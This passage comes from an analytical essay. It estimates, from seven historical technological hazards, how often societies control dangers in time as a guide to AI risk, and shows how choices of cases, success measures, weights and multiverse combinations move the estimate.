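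The uniform prior also gives a range for the underlying success rate. After the evidence, the plausibility of any rate *p* is proportional to

*pˢ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ,

and a 95% interval cuts off the least plausible 2.5% at each end of the scale. With three successes in three cases, the chance that the true rate lies below *p* is *p*⁴. The interval therefore starts where *p*⁴ is 0.025, at about 40%, and ends where *p*⁴ is 0.975, at about 99%.

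Another possible prior adds half a success and half a failure instead of one of each, which corresponds to Freitas-Groff's formula for threatening inventions. The choice of prior matters more when the list is shorter. This one would raise the estimate for three out of three from 80% to 88%, but would leave three out of seven at 44%.

### Three lists from one table

| Hazards counted | Timely successes | Estimate | 95% interval | Chance that the true rate is above half |
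|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA | 3 of 3 | 80% | 40–99% | 94% |
| All seven | 3 of 7 | 44% | 16–76% | 36% |
| CFCs, leaded petrol, asbestos, tobacco | 1 of 4 | 33% | 5–72% | 19% |

The optimist's list is the list of three. The list of four keeps only hazards that scientists have confirmed and for which we know whether control came in time. (Asbestos and tobacco may yet come under control, but too late to count as timely.) The choice of cases alone moves the estimate by 47 percentage points, with no change to the facts about any case.

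However, all three intervals include any true rate between 40% and 72%, so the lists are too short to contradict each other statistically. Two people who quote 80% and 33% at each other have very little evidence between them, even though they will sound as if their evidence is opposed.

### One threshold at a time

A forecaster who distrusts hand-picked lists might start with all seven hazards and apply a single test. In the next table, a hazard whose rating spans two levels passes if either level reaches the cut-off, except in the row for potential severity, where both levels must reach it. If one level were enough in that row too, all seven hazards would pass.

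| Test | Hazards left | Timely successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further test | all seven | 3 of 7 | 44% |
| Potential severity clearly global | leaded petrol, tobacco, nuclear weapons, climate change | 1 of 4 | 33% |
| New in kind | CFCs, nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, climate change | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| Fast onset | nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| High producer concentration | leaded petrol, asbestos, nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA | 2 of 4 | 50% |
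| Realised severity global | leaded petrol, asbestos, tobacco | 0 of 3 | 20% |

The novelty test raises the estimated success rate more than any other test that leaves more than two cases. It removes three of the four failures (leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco) and keeps every success. But those successes include nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA. If we count nuclear weapons as a failure and drop recombinant DNA as a false alarm, the test leaves one success in three cases, and the estimate falls to 40%.

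Counting only fast-onset hazards gives the highest estimate, but this estimate has the weakest support. This choice removes all the slow failures, but it also removes CFCs, the only confirmed hazard in the table that was controlled in time. Of the two remaining cases, one is unfinished and the other may never have been dangerous. The seven cases therefore include no confirmed, settled example to support the claim that societies deal well with fast-moving dangers.

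The test for concentration does not raise the success rate, because it drops CFCs, a success whose makers were only moderately concentrated, and keeps leaded petrol, a failure. Leaving out asbestos, whose rating is uncertain, raises the estimate from 50% to 60%. Lowering the cut-off for concentration to medium adds one success, CFCs, and one failure, climate change, which leaves the estimate at 50%.

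The success rate depends heavily on whether the forecaster measures severity by realised or potential harm. A threshold on realised harm selects on the outcome and leaves only failures, so it belongs in the table as a warning. The strict test of potential harm is legitimate, but it also gives an optimist little support. It excludes CFCs and recombinant DNA because neither was certain to have the potential to kill more than ten million people, which leaves nuclear weapons as the only success.

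### Changing what counts as success

The next table keeps the same three lists but changes the outcome measure. When the measure is eventual control, unfinished cases other than nuclear weapons count as "not yet".

| Hazards counted | Timely control | Eventual control | No catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA | 3 of 3 (80%) | 3 of 3 (80%) | 3 of 3 (80%) |
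| All seven | 3 of 7 (44%) | 4 of 7 (56%) | 7 of 7 (89%) |
| CFCs, leaded petrol, asbestos, tobacco | 1 of 4 (33%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 4 of 4 (83%) |

With all seven hazards included, the choice of measure moves the estimated success rate by 44 points, almost as much as the choice between the optimist's list and the list of four. But 33 of those points come from moving to the last measure, which every hazard in the table passes. Moving from timely to eventual control adds the other 11 points, because only leaded petrol changes from a failure to a success. Among people who agree that success requires control, the choice of cases therefore matters far more than the choice of measure.

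When success means only that no catastrophe has happened, the choice of cases hardly matters. All three lists have perfect records, and their estimates differ only because the rule of succession gives a higher estimate for a longer perfect record. Adding leaded petrol, asbestos, tobacco and climate change to the optimist's list now raises his estimate from 80% to 89%, so he has no reason to leave them out.

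The gap between timely and eventual control is small in the table, but the delay can harm a very large number of people. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an essay from May 2026, argues that people who judge technology by its long-run benefits overlook the harm done along the way, which lasted for generations after the largest technological changes. Leaded petrol is a smaller example. If we look only at whether the world got rid of it, we count it as a success and leave out most of the children it harmed.

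### Weighting cases by resemblance

A threshold either admits a case or excludes it, which is crude when the question is how much a past hazard resembles AI. The alternative is to keep every case and give the more similar ones more weight. If case *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and *yᵢ* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the rate is

Σ*wᵢyᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*.

*Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) derives a formula of this type from a simple condition. If a doctor would give a patient a 30% chance of recovery based on one hospital's records and 50% based on another's, she should give a figure between the two based on both. If her beliefs always combine this way, they must be an average of what each past case suggests, weighted by its similarity to the patient. The rule of succession breaks this condition because it gives 80% for each of two lists of three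 successes but 88% for the lists combined, so the weighted rates below are raw rates, calculated without it.

The theorem doesn't determine which similarities matter. One set of weights could be based on the danger itself, with one point for each rating a hazard shares with uncontrollable AI: extreme potential severity, novelty in kind, fast onset and high concentration. A rating that spans two levels, only one of which matches, earns half a point. "Partly new" is a single level that doesn't match, so it earns nothing. Another set could be based on the industry, with one point each if private companies sold the product, if it was in mass use before it was controlled, and if the sellers ran much of the research into its dangers.

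| Hazard | Weight by danger | Weight by industry | Timely control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1 | 2 | success |
| Leaded petrol | 1 | 3 | failure |
| Asbestos | ½ | 3 | failure |
| Tobacco | ½ | 3 | failure |
| Nuclear weapons | 4 | 0 | credited as a success |
| Recombinant DNA | 2½ | 0 | success, if real |
| Climate change | 1½ | 2 | counted as a failure |
| **Weighted success rate** | **68%** | **15%** | |

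Both sets of weights are reasonable ways to describe how closely each hazard resembles AI, but they produce success rates 53 points apart. In the weights by danger, nuclear weapons carry over a third of the total, so scoring them as a failure cuts the rate from 68% to 32%. The weights by industry give a steadier rate, but only because they give nuclear weapons no weight. Anyone choosing weights for these seven hazards already knows how most of them turned out, so neither set can be called neutral.

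Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, proposed estimating the similarity function from the data instead of letting the forecaster choose it. This makes sense with thousands of patients. With seven hazards, the method would favor novelty, since three of the four hazards that were new in kind count as successes and none of the other three does. But if the three successes had fallen on the seven hazards at random, all of them would have been new in kind 11% of the time. A researcher who tried six unrelated features that each split the hazards four to three would have about an even chance of finding at least one that fit the successes as well as novelty does.

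### Combining several reference classes

Forecasters can also avoid relying on a single list by using several and combining the answers. In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Muehlhauser recommends weighting several reference classes by their relevance, then adjusting for anything specific the forecaster knows. He compares this to choosing a restaurant in a strange city using online reviews, a friend's opinion and your own record with that kind of food. If you then eat a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet, you should adjust your forecast of dinner regardless of the reviews. He also suggests saying "an outside view" rather than "the outside view", to acknowledge that there are others.

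Averaging across classes works best when each class brings separate information, but the hazard classes all draw on the same seven cases. An equal average of the raw rates for the full list and the classes for novelty, fast onset and high concentration is 67%. Nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA, the two cases whose outcomes are most in dispute, are in all four classes. Each case counts for more in a shorter class, so these two together carry 57% of the weight in the average.

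Commenters on *Multitudinous outside views* ran into the same difficulty. One wanted rational weights for the classes, but noted that the set of possible classes has no clear boundary. Another offered $100 for a solution by the end of the following year. The essay's writer replied that weights were better than nothing but that a causal model would help more. Someone forecasting Tesla's share price, for example, should first model how share prices move. The choice of other shares for comparison then matters much less.

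*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* discusses a more formal technique from computer science called multicalibration, which keeps a model's predictions consistent with the observed frequencies in many overlapping classes at once. The paper also warns that two models can pass such checks and still make very different predictions. This can easily happen with only seven cases. A model that memorised the seven outcomes would match the success rate in every class in the table, whether it gave AI a 5% or a 95% chance of success.

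### Every defensible combination

When several reasonable choices give different answers, social scientists can use a multiverse analysis, which reports the result under every defensible combination of choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: list the decisions, find the legitimate alternatives for each, discard the combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis for each remaining combination.

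How well a finding holds up under different choices varies by study. Linde and colleagues reran a study of how much countries' news outlets cover China, using 144 combinations of choices. The estimated effect of trade on coverage was positive in every one, though not always clearly different from zero. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025), by contrast, only 6 of 3,072 combinations reproduced all four results of the original study, and about a third supported at least one opposite claim.

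The method can also be applied to hazards. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) wrote *Multicurious* mainly for quantitative researchers, but they say the same principles hold for qualitative material that people could defensibly code in more than one way, such as the case records. They also distinguish defensible choices from equivalent ones, which answer the same question. Timely control and the absence of catastrophe are both defensible measures of success, but they answer different questions, so mixing them would exaggerate the uncertainty about either. The small multiverse below therefore uses timely control throughout.

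The analysis varies four choices. The list can include all seven hazards, only those new in kind, only those with high concentration, or only those with fast onset. Nuclear weapons can be a success, a failure or left out. Recombinant DNA can be a success or left out as a false alarm, and climate change can be a failure or left out as unfinished. That makes 48 combinations, but climate change is on only two of the lists, so 36 are distinct.

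| List | Combinations | Raw success rates | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 12 | 17–50% | 25–50% |
| New in kind | 12 | 33–100% | 40–80% |
| High concentration | 6 | 0–50% | 20–50% |
| Fast onset | 6 | 0–100%, one undefined | 33–75% |

The undefined rate occurs because leaving out both nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA empties the fast-onset list. The rule of succession still returns 50% for an empty list, and a reader who saw only that figure might mistake it for a finding. Linde and colleagues consider exposing failed combinations one of the method's neglected benefits.

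Other combinations are possible but hard to defend. A forecaster can include only new kinds of hazard, then exclude nuclear weapons and climate change as unfinished and recombinant DNA as a false alarm. There is a reasonable argument for each choice, but together they leave only CFCs, with a success rate of 100%. For this reason, Short and colleagues recommend judging each combination as a whole.

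The multiverse also shows which decisions matter most. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) uses the term "decision sensitivity" for how much results vary across the options within one decision. A simple version averages the estimates under each option and subtracts the lowest average from the highest.

| Decision | Lowest average | Highest average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
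| Which list | 35% (high concentration) | 61% (new in kind) | 26 points |
| Nuclear weapons | 38% (failure) | 57% (success) | 19 points |
| Recombinant DNA | 43% (left out) | 53% (success) | 10 points |
| Climate change, on the two lists that include it | 44% (failure) | 53% (left out) | 9 points |

The choice of list changes the success rate most, but the verdict on nuclear weapons alone changes it nearly three quarters as much. Two forecasters who agree on every threshold could still reach very different rates if one thinks deterrence works and the other thinks we have just been lucky.

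Of the 36 estimates, 18 are below one half, 11 are above it and 7 are exactly one half. These counts don't show that societies usually fail, because a result can turn up often just because many of the combinations are near copies of each other. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, warn against treating such counts as probabilities, a mistake other researchers have named the "illusion of probability".

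Making novelty, onset and concentration optional gives eight reference classes, five of which contain the same two hazards, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA. Counting those five classes separately gives 60 combinations instead of 36, with 23 success rates above one half and 22 below. This reverses which side of one half has more combinations without any new evidence, so the range from 20% to 80% is safer to report.

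Even the range depends on who picks the options. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran this kind of analysis on the same surveys of teenagers. One concluded that digital technology had little association with well-being. The other doubted some of the first team's choices, focused on girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association. Someone who considers it absurd to call nuclear weapons a success would delete a third of the combinations above, and the top of the range would fall from 80% to 75%. Linde and colleagues accept that most researchers can vary only a few important decisions, and advise them to register those decisions in advance, because choosing which ones to vary is another chance to steer the result.

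### Cases that are not independent

All these intervals treat the hazards as separate trials, and several are not. CFCs and leaded petrol had an inventor and two companies in common, and smoking multiplied the deaths from asbestos. If the outcomes of *n* cases have an average correlation of *ρ* with each other, they carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the seven hazards count as about three. The interval for one success in three runs from 7% to 81%, and for two in three from 19% to 93%, so either would rule out very little.

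Nobody knows the right value of *ρ*, and it may differ between pairs. Some links make outcomes less alike, as when the American lawsuit over lead made it easier to act on CFCs. But positive links are the safer assumption where hazards shared companies, regulators and decades. They also mean that a long list provides less evidence than its length suggests, since five products that one agency failed to regulate in the 1950s might be closer to one independent failure than to five.

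### Whether seven cases can support a rate at all

A statistician could object to the whole exercise because the rule of succession and its intervals assume that the cases are like random draws from some population of hazards. These seven are the ones people remember, partly because of how they ended. The interval of 16% to 76% therefore doesn't describe the uncertainty about societies' real record, which could easily lie outside it.

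This objection is correct, and it rules out quoting 44%, or any other figure in these tables, as the rate at which societies control dangerous technology. It does not affect the comparisons. The estimate falls from 80% to 33% when one list replaces another, however the cases were chosen, and we can measure that change without knowing which list is best. Rohrer and colleagues defend multiverse analysis similarly, comparing it to the textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion, which understates the real uncertainty but remains a useful baseline for people who don't take it too seriously.

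The swings are large partly because the list is short. Changing the verdict on one hazard moves the estimate by 1/(*n* + 2), which is 11 points with seven cases and about one point with a hundred. On a list of a hundred hazards, the argument about nuclear weapons would hardly affect the rate. The effect of a threshold might not shrink as the list grows. If societies control new kinds of hazard more often than familiar ones, a class restricted to new hazards will have a higher success rate however many cases it contains. The gap will close as cases are added if the pattern among these seven is a coincidence.
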